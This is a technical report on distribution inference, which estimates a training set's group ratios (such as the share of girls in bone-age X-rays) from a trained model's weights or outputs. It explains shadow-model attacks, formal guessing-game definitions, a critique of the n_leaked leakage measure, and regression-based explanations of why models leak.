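# Distributional property leakage: how much of a training set's group composition can be recovered from a trained model

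## What it means for a model to reveal its training set's composition

Distributional leakage is what a trained machine-learning model reveals about the overall statistics of its training data, rather than about any single record. Suppose a hospital trains a model on X-rays of children's hands to estimate bone age, the age that matches how far a child's bones have matured. The hospital shares the model but keeps the X-rays private. An outsider who studies the model can work out, to within a few percentage points, what share of the patients were girls, even though the model outputs only an age.

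Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, simulated this case with a public collection of X-rays, playing both the hospital and the outsider. Two US children's hospitals had supplied the images for a 2017 radiology competition. The training part holds 12,611 images, 5,778 of girls and 6,833 of boys, according to *BAE-ViT*, a paper on automatic bone-age estimation. Suri and Evans simplified the model's task to predicting whether a child was over or under 132 months (11 years). They trained models on sets containing between 20% and 80% girls, then, as the outsider, estimated the share of girls from each model. The mean squared error was 0.001, a typical miss of about three percentage points. Guessing 50% every time would have given a mean squared error of about 0.04, a typical miss of 20 points.

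Models that estimate bone age from X-rays make it unusually easy for an outsider to recover the sex mix of the training set. Cavallo, Mohn and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluation of Bone Age in Children* that girls' bones are more mature than boys' at the same age, and that their growth plates close roughly two years earlier. The sex mix of the X-rays therefore directly affects what a model learns about bones and age. Other models leak far less. When Suri and Evans tried to estimate the share of white people in the training data of a model that predicts income from US census records, they barely beat a constant guess of one half (a squared error of 0.091 against about 0.1).

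### Weights, access and shadow models

A model of this kind is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes the usual method. The training program takes a few records at a time, compares the model's predictions with the right answers, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights stay fixed after training ends. The hospital can then delete the X-rays and the model will work as before, so anything the model retains from them is in the weights.

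The share of training records that belong to a given group is the group ratio, written α, a number between 0 and 1. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, express the training distribution as a mixture:

α · D₊ + (1 − α) · D₋

Here D₊ would be the distribution of girls' X-rays and D₋ that of boys'. Drawing a record means choosing "girl" with probability α or "boy" with probability 1 − α, then picking an X-ray of that sex at random. The statistic the outsider wants to learn is called the property. The outsider could be an auditor or a researcher rather than an attacker, so "observer" is a better word.

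How much an observer can do depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, the observer can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, which may be a probability for each answer or just the answer. With white-box access, the observer has the weights, as happens when a company ships a model inside a medical device. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts privacy attacks on models into a common form, adds a grey zone between the two, where the observer knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its weights. Anyone with the weights can also run the model, so white-box access is never less useful in principle, but a particular white-box attack can still do worse than a black-box one. Suri and colleagues tested whether attacks could tell if a bone-age model had been trained on data with 50% or 20% girls. Their best black-box attack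 was right 99.9% of the time and their white-box attack 99.4%. These figures are distinguishing accuracies, which measure how often the observer correctly identifies which of two candidate distributions a model was trained on, with 50% for pure guessing.

The observer learns to infer the ratio from example models, because it isn't visible in the weights. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The observer collects similar data, in our case other children's X-rays, and assembles many training sets from it, some with 50% girls and some with 20%. On each set, the observer trains a shadow model, which has the same design as the model under study (the target model) but a known ratio in its training data. The observer then trains a meta-classifier, which takes a model's weights, or its outputs on a fixed list of queries, and predicts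 the property of that model's training data. Finally, the observer applies the meta-classifier to the target model. Suri and Evans trained 800 shadow models for each candidate ratio. Their observer also had X-rays from the same public collection as the hospital's, though never the same images, and a real outsider might struggle to find data that similar.

### Where the question came from

The idea of training one model to inspect another for this purpose goes back to *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* by Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), which a journal published in 2015. Their concern was commercial, and they wrote that they were "not interested in privacy leaks". If two speech recognisers use the same well-known algorithm and one works better, the difference must come from its training data, and a competitor who learned what was in that data might copy the advantage.

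The researchers had no legal permission to take apart a commercial product, so they worked on open-source equivalents. The first was a speech recogniser that stores, for each speech sound, a set of means and variances describing recordings of that sound. From these numbers, a decision tree used as a meta-classifier predicted whether the recogniser had been trained only on speakers of Indian English. It classified 922 of 1,016 test entries correctly, and 306 of 314 when the researchers kept only the five most informative sounds. The second target was a classifier that distinguished web traffic from other network traffic. The meta-classifier predicted whether the web examples in its training set were all visits to Google or included none, and was correct for 5,098 of 5,291 entries.

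Both tests were easier than they look, because each entry is a fragment of a model rather than a whole one, and because they compared all with none, where a real question would compare 40% with 50%. The traffic classifier was also a support vector machine, which keeps some of its training records, so a meta-classifier that reads those is partly reading the data. But the speech recogniser stored no recordings, and its averages still revealed its speakers' accent. Ateniese and colleagues called this a new type of leakage and said they would not try to define it formally.

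The literature has two names for the attempt to recover such a statistic, distribution inference and property inference. The second is older, and Suri and colleagues connect it with early work that looked only at the ratio of records with some attribute. Its meaning has also shifted. De Cristofaro uses it for learning something true of only part of the training inputs, such as that Alice appears in some of the photos used to train Bob's model. Some papers even used "attribute inference", which the US standards institute NIST reserves for guessing a hidden fact about one person's record in its glossary entry *attribute inference attacks*. Suri and Evans used the older name in a short version of their paper, *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), but switched to "distribution inference" in the long version, where they stress that the observer wants to learn about the distribution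 and not the particular dataset. Both names are still in use, and *QuanText* (2026), on protecting such statistics in shared text data, gives both for the same attack.

### The guessing game

Suri and Evans supplied the missing definition in the form of a game, a device that cryptographers use to say exactly what breaking a system would mean. They adapted it from an existing game for membership inference, the attempt to find out whether one particular record was in the training data. A trainer and an observer start with the same public knowledge. They both know a general distribution D, here hand X-rays with the children's ages, and two functions, G₀ and G₁, each of which turns D into an altered version of itself. Let G₀ make the population 50% girls and G₁ make it 20% girls. Then:

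1. The trainer flips a fair coin in secret. The result, b, is 0 or 1.
2. The trainer samples a dataset S from the matching distribution, G₀(D) or G₁(D).
3. The trainer trains a model M on S.
4. The trainer hands over M, or lets the observer query it, and keeps b and S hidden.
5. The observer applies some procedure to M and names a distribution. Call this guess b̂.

The observer's advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

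Adv = | Pr(b̂ = 1 when b = 1) − Pr(b̂ = 1 when b = 0) |

An observer who ignores the model guesses "20% girls" equally often whichever way the coin fell, so their advantage is 0. A perfect observer has an advantage of 1. Because the coin is fair, the advantage equals twice the distinguishing accuracy, minus one. An accuracy of 75% therefore gives an advantage of 0.5, and the 99.9% accuracy for bone age gives 0.998.

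An observer's accuracy has to be compared with what they could achieve by guessing without the model. If nine hospitals in ten had balanced data, an observer who always guessed "balanced" would be right 90% of the time. Salem and colleagues therefore define the advantage for any starting odds as (accuracy − G) / (1 − G), where G is the success rate of someone who has only prior knowledge. When G is 90%, an accuracy of 95% gives an advantage of 0.5, the same as an accuracy of 75% with a fair coin, where G is 50%.

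The game's main restriction, as Suri and Evans acknowledge, is that the observer chooses both candidate ratios. If the hospital's real share is 35%, for example, neither 50% nor 20% is correct. The candidates only have to be hypotheses worth testing, however, and need not be close to the truth. Setting one ratio to zero tests whether a group was present at all, a special case that *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) points out.

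Winning the game also doesn't show which difference between the training sets the observer detected. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a hypothetical insurer who works out whether a hospital's sepsis model was trained on intensive-care patients or emergency-department patients. The two cohorts differ in age, severity of illness and how many patients have sepsis. The insurer could identify the right cohort from any one of these differences, so a correct answer alone would not establish that the model had revealed the age mix.

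### Estimating a ratio instead of choosing between two

Most people who want to know a ratio don't have two candidates in mind. They want the number. Hartmann and colleagues widen the game to allow for this. The trainer now draws an index r at random from any set R, each value of which stands for one training distribution, and the observer returns an estimate r̂. A distance function d measures how bad a miss is. The advantage becomes the improvement over the best blind guess:

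Adv = d₀ − (average distance between r and r̂)

where d₀ is the smallest average distance that anyone could achieve with one fixed answer and no model.

For a group ratio, R is the interval from 0 to 1. If d is the plain difference, the best blind guess is one half, which is off by a quarter on average, so d₀ = 1/4. An observer whose estimates are off by 0.03 on average has an advantage of 0.22 out of a possible 0.25. For two candidates, the new definition matches the old one, except that the advantage is accuracy minus one half. This is half of Suri and Evans's figure, so advantages reported under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

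The blind guess's average error of one quarter assumes that every ratio from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is unrealistic for hospitals. If everyone knows that children's hospitals see between 40% and 60% girls, a blind guess of one half misses by only 0.05 on average. An observer with an average error of 0.05 would have an advantage of 0.20 under the first assumption and none under the second. The definition allows either assumption because R can be any set, but someone has to choose R, and a wide choice makes an attack look strong.

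### The sample and the distribution behind it

A hospital worried about its share of girls could mean the share among the X-rays it used or the share in the population those X-rays came from. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) treats these as separate secrets and defines each one separately. In one of its examples, everybody knows how common a disease is overall, and a hospital wants to hide the fraction of its own patients who have it. The hospital's secret is about a sample, whereas a company that wants to hide which customers it targets has a secret about a distribution.

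Suri and Evans's game concerns only the distribution from which the training records are drawn. The share of girls in the training set can differ from α, their share in the distribution, but the difference is likely to be smaller when there are more records. If n records are drawn independently, the share in the sample varies around α with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/n). When α = 0.5, the standard deviation for 100 records is 0.05, so about 19 samples in 20 will have between 40% and 60% girls. For 10,000 records it is 0.005, and the range is 49% to 51%.

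The training program never touches the distribution, only the sample, and this puts a ceiling on every attack. Imagine an observer who can count the girls in a training set of 100 exactly and must say whether the population had 50% or 40%. The best rule is to say 50% when the count is 45 or more. It is right about 84% of the time. No analysis of the weights can beat that, because a set of 100 sometimes simply looks like the other population. With 10,000 records the two candidates are about twenty standard deviations apart and the ceiling is 100% for all practical purposes. The one-in-six error returns only when the candidates are as close as 50% and 49%. (Suri and Evans build their measure of leak size, n_leaked, on the same comparison with records drawn directly.)

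So for large training sets the distinction hardly affects measurements. Zhang and colleagues say it matters when the dataset is small or is an unlikely draw from its distribution. The published experiments cannot settle which of the two numbers a model reveals, because Suri and colleagues sub-sample their data to reach a chosen α, which makes the two nearly equal by construction. The distribution can also be described in more than one way. If a hospital has an unusual number of diabetic patients, its patients can be described as an odd sample of the region or as a fair sample of the people who go to that hospital. The second description fits the game, and I expect an outsider would usually want the same number under either.

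### Properties that are the task, and properties that are no ratio

Early work mostly tried to infer properties with no obvious connection to the model's task, such as accent for a speech recogniser. Ramakrishna and Dán (2022), in *Inferring Class Label Distribution of Training Data from Classifiers*, instead try to infer the share of training records that carry each label the model learns to predict. They argue that industrial and healthcare users often regard these proportions as sensitive. A manufacturer, for example, would not want a fault detector to reveal its fault rate. Their meta-classifier uses the shadow models' weights and their accuracy on some extra data, and it achieved a relative improvement of up to 52% over earlier methods.

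In the game, G₀ and G₁ can differ in the share of children over 11, which is the label proportion, as easily as in the share of girls. Whether a property is side information depends on the task. Suri and colleagues also trained models to tell a child's sex from the X-ray, and for those models the share of girls is the label proportion. Suri and Evans chose 132 months as their age threshold because it splits the children about evenly, so an observer who recovers that split learns about their choice of threshold and little about the patients.

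The definition also covers properties of graphs, which are networks of linked items. Suri and Evans trained models to predict the subject of computer science papers from a citation network, and the property they studied was the average number of links per paper. An earlier definition, based on the share of records with some yes-or-no attribute, could not express this property, because a paper's links depend on the other papers in the network. The game can express it with a G₀ that yields networks with an average of 13 links and a G₁ that yields networks with some other average between 9 and 17. A meta-classifier that estimated the average directly had a mean squared error of 0.393, a typical error of about 0.6 links. Its error was even lower on averages of 12.5 and 13.5, which were not in its training data.

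This example fits less closely than the X-rays do. Suri and Evans changed the average by removing papers with many links or papers with few, which must also alter other features of the network. The records in a network are also not independent draws, so the arithmetic for 100 and 10,000 records does not apply. Suri's plain-language account, *On the Risks of Distribution Inference*, gives a hypothetical case where the property would be useful, in which someone planning to hide a botnet in a company's servers learns from the company's fault-detection model how many steps apart the machines typically are.

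### Learning statistics is what a model is for

In the game, anything an observer can learn about the training distribution from the model counts as leakage. But a model is useful only because it has learned statistics of that distribution. Suri and Evans concede that the attacks are hard to tell apart from "the intrinsic purpose of statistical machine learning", and Ateniese and colleagues had already said that classifiers will inherently reveal some information.

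Suri and Evans criticize earlier definitions, including one by Zhang and colleagues, for not distinguishing attacks from permissible inferences. In their own game, that distinction depends on whoever picks G₀ and G₁. Suppose G₀ leaves the X-ray data unchanged and G₁ shuffles the ages, so that the bones in an image are no longer related to the recorded age. An observer can tell which distribution a model was trained on by checking whether it predicts age accurately. The observer's advantage is close to 1, but the observer has learned only that the hospital's model works.

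One way to exclude such cases is to consider what the model's producer intended. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) defines the target as a property that the producer "did not intend to share". This matches ordinary speech, but it means that whether the same weights leak depends on the hospital's intentions, and a hospital that never thought about the sex ratio in its data had no intention either way. Zhang and colleagues have the data owner list the secrets beforehand, which records the decision but misses anything the owner forgot. Neither approach settles whether the leak does any harm.

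Hartmann and colleagues ask when leakage is unavoidable and when a trainer could prevent it. By this standard, a doctor has no reason to object if a bone-age model reflects the fact that girls mature earlier, since the model may need this to be accurate. Revealing the share of girls in one hospital's archive would be preventable leakage, provided that a model could estimate bone age equally well without revealing it.

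## Expressing the leak as a number of records

Distinguishing accuracy depends on the two candidate ratios as well as on the model. Suppose an observer sees only one record from the training distribution. If the candidates are 20% and 90% women, the best rule is to answer 90% for a woman's record and 20% for a man's, which is right 85% of the time. If the candidates are 50% and 52%, the equivalent rule is right 51% of the time. In general, the best accuracy from one record is one half plus half the gap between the ratios.

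An accuracy of 70% would therefore be remarkable for telling a 50% share from a 52% share, but it is poor for telling 20% from 90%. Suri and Evans got about 70% on the latter pair when they used a meta-classifier to infer the share of women in the census data used to train an income-prediction model, which is less accurate than guessing from a single record drawn at random from that data.

The measure n_leaked is the number of records drawn from the training distribution that would be as informative about the ratio as the attack. It is meant to allow comparisons between attacks on different pairs of ratios. It has one formula for attacks that choose between two ratios and another for attacks that estimate a ratio.

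### The two formulas

For a choice between two ratios, let a be the smaller ratio, b the larger and ω the distinguishing accuracy. Then:

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(r), where r is the larger of a/b and (1 − b)/(1 − a)

At an accuracy of 95%, the numerator is log(0.19), or −1.66. For 50% against 100%, r is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.69, so n_leaked is 2.4, which Suri and Evans give as about 3. For 50% against 52%, r is 0.96 and its logarithm is −0.039, so n_leaked is about 42. As intended, the same accuracy gives a higher n_leaked for the harder pair. Suri and colleagues add the example of 50% against 51%, for which n_leaked is about 84.

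For an estimate, let α be the true ratio and e the squared error of the attack. Then:

n_leaked = α(1 − α) / e

Suppose an observer draws n random records from the training distribution and reports the share of women among them. If the true share is α, the squared error of that estimate is α(1 − α)/n on average. Setting this equal to the attack's squared error and solving for n gives the number of records the observer would need to match the attack's accuracy. For an attack with a squared error of 0.001 on a training distribution with 50% women, that number is 0.25/0.001, or 250 records.

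The two formulas fail in opposite directions, though both look reasonable. The calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report unless a source is named.

### Choosing between two ratios: the score is too low

An observer would need about 6,800 records to tell 50% women from 52% with 95% accuracy. The observer counts the women and answers 52% if their share is above 51%. With n records, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.5/√n. For the rule to be right 95% of the time, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations from each candidate share. It lies 0.01 from each, so √n must be about 82. With only 42 records, the best rule is right about 55% of the time.

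| Candidate ratios | Accuracy | n_leaked | Records needed in a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 100% | 95% | 2.4 | 4 |
| 50% and 20% | 89.8% | 2.1 | 15 to 16 |
| 50% and 52% | 95% | 42 | about 6,800 |
| 50% and 51% | 95% | 84 | about 27,000 |

Suri and Evans derive an upper limit on the accuracy that anyone could reach with n records, set it equal to the attack's accuracy, and solve for n. If the limit were exact, n would be the number of records needed to reach that accuracy, but the limit is far too high when the two ratios are close.

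A woman's record is 1.04 times as likely when the share of women is 52% as when it is 50%, and a man's record is 0.96 times as likely. In a mixed sample, the evidence from women's and men's records almost cancels out, and the small remainder builds up slowly. The proof instead counts every record at the full factor of 1.04, which overstates the information in an average record about 49 times. It then converts information into accuracy with a general inequality that is loose by a further factor of about three. Together, these two factors account for the difference between 42 and 6,800.

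Halving the gap between the ratios doubles n_leaked but quadruples the number of records an observer needs. The quadrupling is a standard statistical result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that telling two biased coins apart with 99% reliability takes a number of tosses proportional to one over the gap squared, and that no rule can do it with fewer. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows more generally that, when two distributions are equally likely beforehand, the number of samples needed is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of one over the error rate, divided by the Hellinger divergence, a measure of how far apart the distributions are. For 50% against 52% and an error rate of 5%, this gives about 15,000, which agrees with 6,800 up to a constant factor.

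So n_leaked is a minimum. An observer with fewer records could not have matched the attack, and one with exactly that many usually couldn't either. Suri and colleagues correctly describe the score as the minimum number of records, but they also describe it, incorrectly, as equivalent to an optimal test on that many records.

The error makes attacks look weaker than they are. Suri and Evans conclude that, except on bone age, most of their attacks on group ratios are less accurate than the best test on two sampled records. For distinguishing a ratio of 50% from one of 20%, their formula gives that test an accuracy of 89%, but the correct figure is about 70%. An attack with 80% accuracy would therefore seem to reveal less than two records do, when it reveals about as much as seven. Similarly, Suri and colleagues equate an accuracy of 75% with a score of 1.0 and treat anything below it as less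 than one record would reveal. Over the pairs of ratios they tested, one record allows an average accuracy of only 65%.

The correction raises the score of their own attack. On a newer set of US census data, the attack distinguished training sets that were 50% women from ones that were 20% women with 89.8% accuracy (see the table above). This is equivalent to 15 or 16 records, rather than the published 2.1. For the share of white people, it reached 92.4% accuracy on the same two ratios. The direct test needs 19 records to match that, while the published score is 2.7.

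The score also becomes unstable near 100% accuracy, because the formula has no finite value for a perfect attack. Suri and colleagues report a score of 20.1 for bone age at 99.9% accuracy, but the formula gives 11.7. A score of 20.1 would require 99.998% accuracy. They report the same two figures for the reversed task, in which the model predicts sex and the observer infers the age mix, so 20.1 may be a perfect result that they capped to keep the score finite. An observer who sampled X-rays instead would need about 90 to reach 99.9% accuracy.

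The score also fails at its intended purpose of putting different pairs of ratios on one scale. The number of records the direct test needs is less than twice the score for 50% against 100%, about seven times the score for 50% against 20%, and 160 times the score for 50% against 52%. The score ranks attacks correctly within a single pair, but plain accuracy also does this.

Suri and Evans also give a formula for the average number of links per paper in a citation network. It assumes the link counts follow Zipf's law, under which a few papers have very many links and most have few. The proof uses the same kind of upper limit, so the median score of about 31 for their citation network is also a minimum, provided the link counts still follow Zipf's law after they remove papers to change the average.

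### Estimating one ratio: the score is too high

Suri and Evans demonstrated the problem by taking the meta-classifiers that estimate a ratio and using them to choose between two candidate ratios, picking whichever was closer to the estimate. For the share of women in the census data, the meta-classifiers had a median score of 0.3 records when choosing, but scored 8.8 when estimating. For bone age, the scores were 15 and 269.4.

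Part of the difference comes from the low scores for choosing. The rest comes from the estimation formula, which gives a positive score even to an observer who always answers 50% without looking at the model. When the true share is 10% or 90%, this observer's squared error is 0.16 and the formula gives 0.6 records. At 20% or 80% it gives 1.8, at 30% or 70% it gives 5.25, and at 40% or 60% it gives 24. At exactly 50% the error is zero and the score is infinite. Excluding that case, the observer's average over ratios from 10% to 90% is 7.9 records.

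The published scores for the census data are 8.8 for sex and 6.0 for race. Suri and Evans call these figures means in one table and medians in another, and they exclude only ratios of 0 and 1. If the figures are medians, the comparable score for a blind observer is 5.25. If they are means, it is infinite, or 7.9 without the 50% case. The score for race is not clear evidence of a leak under any of these readings.

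The formula is algebraically correct, but it compares the attack with someone who counts records and has no prior expectation about the ratio, whereas the meta-classifier was trained on shadow models with ratios spread evenly around 50%. Estimates that lean towards 50% will be nearly right when the true ratio is close to 50%, and because the formula divides by the squared error, these few cases raise the average enormously. Suri and Evans report that their meta-classifiers do lean this way, with the smallest errors near 50%.

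A fairer comparison gives the record-counter the same prior knowledge. Suppose the observer knows that the ratio is one of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, all equally likely. Always answering 50% has a mean squared error of 0.1. Now let the observer see one record, and answer 70% if it is a woman's and 30% if it is a man's. The error falls to 0.06. With more records, the observer can rely more on the share in the sample and less on the prior guess of 50%. The number of records that brings the error down to e is then:

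n = A × (1/e − 1/e₀)

where e₀ is the blind guess's mean squared error and A is the average of α(1 − α) over the ratios tested. A blind guess now scores zero. For ratios from 0% to 100%, A is 0.15 and e₀ is 0.1. For bone age, where Suri and Evans tested only 20% to 80%, A is 0.21 and e₀ is 0.04.

The table applies this to all five of their estimation results. Two come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. One CelebA model detects smiles, and the observer infers the share of women. The other predicts sex, and the observer infers the share of old people.

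| Training data and property | Published n_leaked | Mean squared error | Blind guess | Error removed | Records, given the same prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, sex | 269.4 | 0.001 | 0.04 | about 97% | about 200 |
| CelebA, sex | 10.6 | 0.030 | 0.1 | 70% | 3.5 |
| CelebA, age | 5.1 | 0.047 | 0.1 | 53% | 1.7 |
| Census, sex | 8.8 | 0.053 | 0.1 | 47% | 1.3 |
| Census, race | 6.0 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.1 |

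The published scores also rank the results wrongly. The age mix of CelebA has the lowest score of the five, below race in the census data, although the squared error for age is about half that for race. Anyone relying on n_leaked would conclude that the census model reveals race more readily than the CelebA model reveals age, even though the attack on race recovered almost nothing.

The bone-age leak remains large after correction under any plausible choice of baseline. The corrected figure could be from about 135 to 415 records, because Suri and Evans report the error to only three decimals. The leak of CelebA's sex mix is real but modest. For the census data, the estimate of the share of women is slightly more accurate than one record would allow.

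The census figure for race, however, is weak evidence of how much information about racial composition such models contain, because it measures only one attack, which reads the weights. Suri and colleagues later achieved 92.4% accuracy by querying models trained on newer census data, which shows that a better attack can infer the racial mix of the training data from a model for the same task. They did not test how well their attack estimates a ratio. They describe attacks that estimate a ratio as strictly more powerful than those that choose between two candidates, but say they need much more computation and leave them to future work.

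### What to report instead

An estimation error is easiest to interpret when compared with the error of a blind guess over the same range of ratios. For bone age, the attack's error was 3 points and the blind guess's was 20. The error at each ratio should also be reported, because an average can obscure the fact that an attack works only near 50%.

Some later work reports results in this way. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives the average difference between the predicted and true ratios for language models fine-tuned on medical dialogues. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) studies attacks that try to infer a group's share from records in a protected form. It subtracts the attack's average error from that of an estimator that never sees the protected records, so a positive difference means that access to them made the estimates more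 accurate on average.

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) scores guesses of a sensitive attribute by the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate with access to the success rate without it. A blind guess also scores zero on this measure, but improvements on a strong prior score low. Going from 50% to 75% multiplies the success rate by 1.5, while going from 90% to 95% multiplies it by only 1.06, although Salem and colleagues' advantage is the same for both. Reports of either score should therefore include the two success rates.

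Research on guessing facts about individuals went through a similar correction. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) recounts how John Abowd, then at the US Census Bureau, argued that the published 2010 census data were highly vulnerable, based on the accuracy of a reconstruction attack. Compared with assigning people the majority race or ethnicity, the attack showed no vulnerability.

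When an attack chooses between two ratios, its accuracy should be reported with both ratios and the accuracy that one record would allow, which is quick to calculate. Anyone who wants a number of records can get it from the direct test. Suri and Evans also report the smallest gap between two ratios at which their best attack was right at least 75% of the time on average. This figure is simpler than n_leaked and avoids its problems. The gap was 20 percentage points for bone age, 50 for the share of women in both the census data and CelebA, and 60 for race and for age. Reaching 75% accuracy takes one record at a gap of 50 points and about 11 at a gap of 20 points, such as 50% against 30%.

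## How group ratios and noise levels get into the weights

A model's weights can reveal a group ratio only if training on a different mix of people would have produced different weights. Hartmann and colleagues give three reasons why it might. The relation between inputs and labels may differ between the candidate populations, the model may have a form that cannot represent the relation, or the training set may be too small to pin the relation down. They demonstrate each in linear regression, where a formula gives the weights. The labels there follow

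Y = β₀ + β₁X + ε

where X is the input, β₀ the intercept, β₁ the slope, and ε a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Training finds the line with the smallest squared error on the training records. With enough data, the fitted slope approaches β₁.

### Groups with different outcomes

If the two candidate populations have different slopes, the fitted slope approaches one value or the other, and an observer who knows both values can tell which population the data came from. Hartmann and colleagues imagine an online sports shop whose model uses the time of year to predict who will buy a surfboard. Customers in the northern hemisphere buy more boards in June, July and August, while those in the southern hemisphere buy fewer. A competitor can tell from the sign of the weights on those months which hemisphere the shop's customers live in. A perfect model leaks the most in this case, so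 the trainer cannot reduce the leak by making the model more accurate.

A mixture of two groups has the same effect by degrees. Take one X-ray, and suppose that 70% of boys with bones like these are over 11 but only 30% of girls are, because girls' bones mature earlier. (The percentages are invented.) Let α be the share of boys in the training set, and suppose such X-rays are equally common among boys and girls. A well-fitted model that has no access to the child's sex predicts the share of all training children with such bones who are over 11:

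prediction = 0.7α + 0.3(1 − α) = 0.3 + 0.4α

A prediction of 0.58 therefore means that 70% of the children in the training set were boys. If the two rates were equal, the prediction would be the same for every α, so α could not be recovered from it.

The observer must know both rates to invert the formula, and the estimate of α is more precise when the rates are further apart. Here, an error of 0.02 in the model's prediction puts the estimate off by 0.05. With rates of 52% and 48%, the same error would put it off by 0.5, too far off to be useful.

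The observer also needs to know how common the X-ray is among children of each sex. Suppose it is three times as common among boys as among girls. When 70% of the training children are boys, boys make up 87.5% of the children with such X-rays, and the model predicts 0.65. An observer who applied the simple formula would conclude that the training set was 87.5% boys. If only boys have such X-rays, the model predicts 0.7 whatever the ratio. In practice, the observer can avoid these calculations by training shadow models and seeing what they predict at each ratio, but this requires training data in which the rates are about right.

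This also explains why it matters whether the group is one of the model's inputs. Hartmann and colleagues prove that if sex is a column in the data, changing the share of women by resampling does not change the relation between inputs and labels. The model can learn one rule for women and another for men, and neither rule depends on how many of each there are. X-rays are an intermediate case because they contain some information about sex. Models that Suri and colleagues trained to predict a child's sex from an X-ray were right only about 66% of the time. A bone-age model therefore cannot reliably separate boys from girls and has to average over them, which probably accounts for much of the unusually large leak.

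*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* uses a similar product, the gap between two groups' prediction rates multiplied by the shift in their shares, as an upper limit on the observer's advantage. This limit fails in the X-ray example. If all the X-rays look like the one above, the model predicts 0.58 for every boy and every girl. There is no gap between the groups, so the limit is zero, but the observer can still work out the ratio from 0.58. The proof is about how one fixed model's predictions change between two populations, whereas the observer in the guessing game has to tell two models apart.

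### Models that cannot fit the relation

Now suppose that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both populations. A model that learned it perfectly would reveal nothing about which population it came from. Hartmann and colleagues show what happens to a model that can't learn it. The labels follow Y = X + 1 + ε, but the model is a line that has to pass through the origin, Y = βX. With plenty of data, its fitted slope is

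β = 1 + E[X] / E[X²]

where E stands for the average over the population. If the inputs in the second population are c times as large, the slope there is 1 + E[X] / (c·E[X²]). (The paper's own derivation multiplies by c where it should divide, but the slopes differ either way.) The exception is when the inputs average zero. Both slopes are then 1, and the slope gives nothing away however much data there is.

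The same thing happens with a group ratio. Let everyone in group A have X = 1, so that their labels average 2, and everyone in group B have X = 2, so that theirs average 3. No line through the origin fits both groups, since A needs a slope of 2 and B a slope of 1.5. The fitted slope is a compromise that depends on the share α of group A:

β = (6 − 4α) / (4 − 3α)

The slope is 1.5 when no records are from A, 1.6 when half are, and 2 when all are. An observer who knows the true relation and each group's inputs can use the slope to solve for α, the share of records from A. If the model had an intercept, it would fit both groups exactly, with a slope of 1 at every mix that includes both.

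Statisticians knew of this effect long before anyone studied it as a leak. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) states it for ordinary straight-line fits. Among populations that share the same average label for each input, the fitted line depends on how the inputs are distributed if and only if that average is not a straight-line function of the input. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends the idea to other kinds of regression and defines a misspecified model as one whose fit depends on the input distribution. By that definition, every misspecified model carries some information about the inputs in its training data.

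The misfit reveals nothing about the group ratio if both groups have the same input distribution, because changing the ratio then leaves the overall input distribution unchanged. Buja and colleagues also note that a straight line approximates a curve well over a narrow range. If the groups have similar inputs, their ratio would therefore have only a small effect on the model, even a badly specified one.

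### Training sets that are too small

A model of the right form can still leak, because a finite training set never determines the slope exactly. In linear regression the fitted slope varies around the true one with variance

σ² / (n·s²)

where n is the number of records and s² the variance of the inputs. Widely spread inputs pin the line down better. If the inputs in one population are twice as spread out as in the other, the slope's standard deviation is half as large. An observer who sees a slope far from the true value should therefore guess that the inputs were bunched together. With a slope drawn from a normal distribution, the best rule is right about 66% of the time.

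Hartmann and colleagues suggest collecting more data as a protection, noting that both variances shrink to zero as n grows. More data protects the trainer only because real observers don't know precisely the quantities that the best rule requires. The two standard deviations shrink in proportion, so the rule is still right 66% of the time with a billion records. To apply it, the observer must know the true slope, the error variance, the number of records and both spreads, and must read the fitted slope to more decimal places as n grows.

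For group ratios, the relevant quantity is the number of records from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, analyse a linear model in which two groups share their slopes but have separate intercepts. The expected squared error on group g is about

σ²(1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

where n_g is the number of training records from that group, n the total number and d the number of shared inputs. Only a group's own records help to estimate its intercept, so the smaller group has the larger error. The group is an input to this model, which rules out a leak through different outcomes, and the ratio still affects the weights.

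In such a simple model, training on 1,000 records from the smaller group leaves the error on that group only 0.1% above the minimum. An observer would need about eight million test records from the group to measure this excess with a standard error of half its size. With 10 training records, the excess is 10% and 800 test records are enough. Even an exact measurement would be weak evidence, because the formula describes the average over many training runs and the observer has only one model.

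Complex models learn more about each group than an intercept, and their errors fall more slowly. When Rolf and colleagues trained an image classifier on animals and vehicles, the error on each group fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images from that group. The total number of images hardly mattered, though for book reviews the total mattered as well. Such differences can be large enough to detect by querying the model. In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) used performance gaps between demographic groups to detect that a group was under-represented in the training data. Their method had an AUC of 80% to 100%, where AUC is the probability that it ranks a model trained on such data above one that wasn't.

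### Experiments on neural networks

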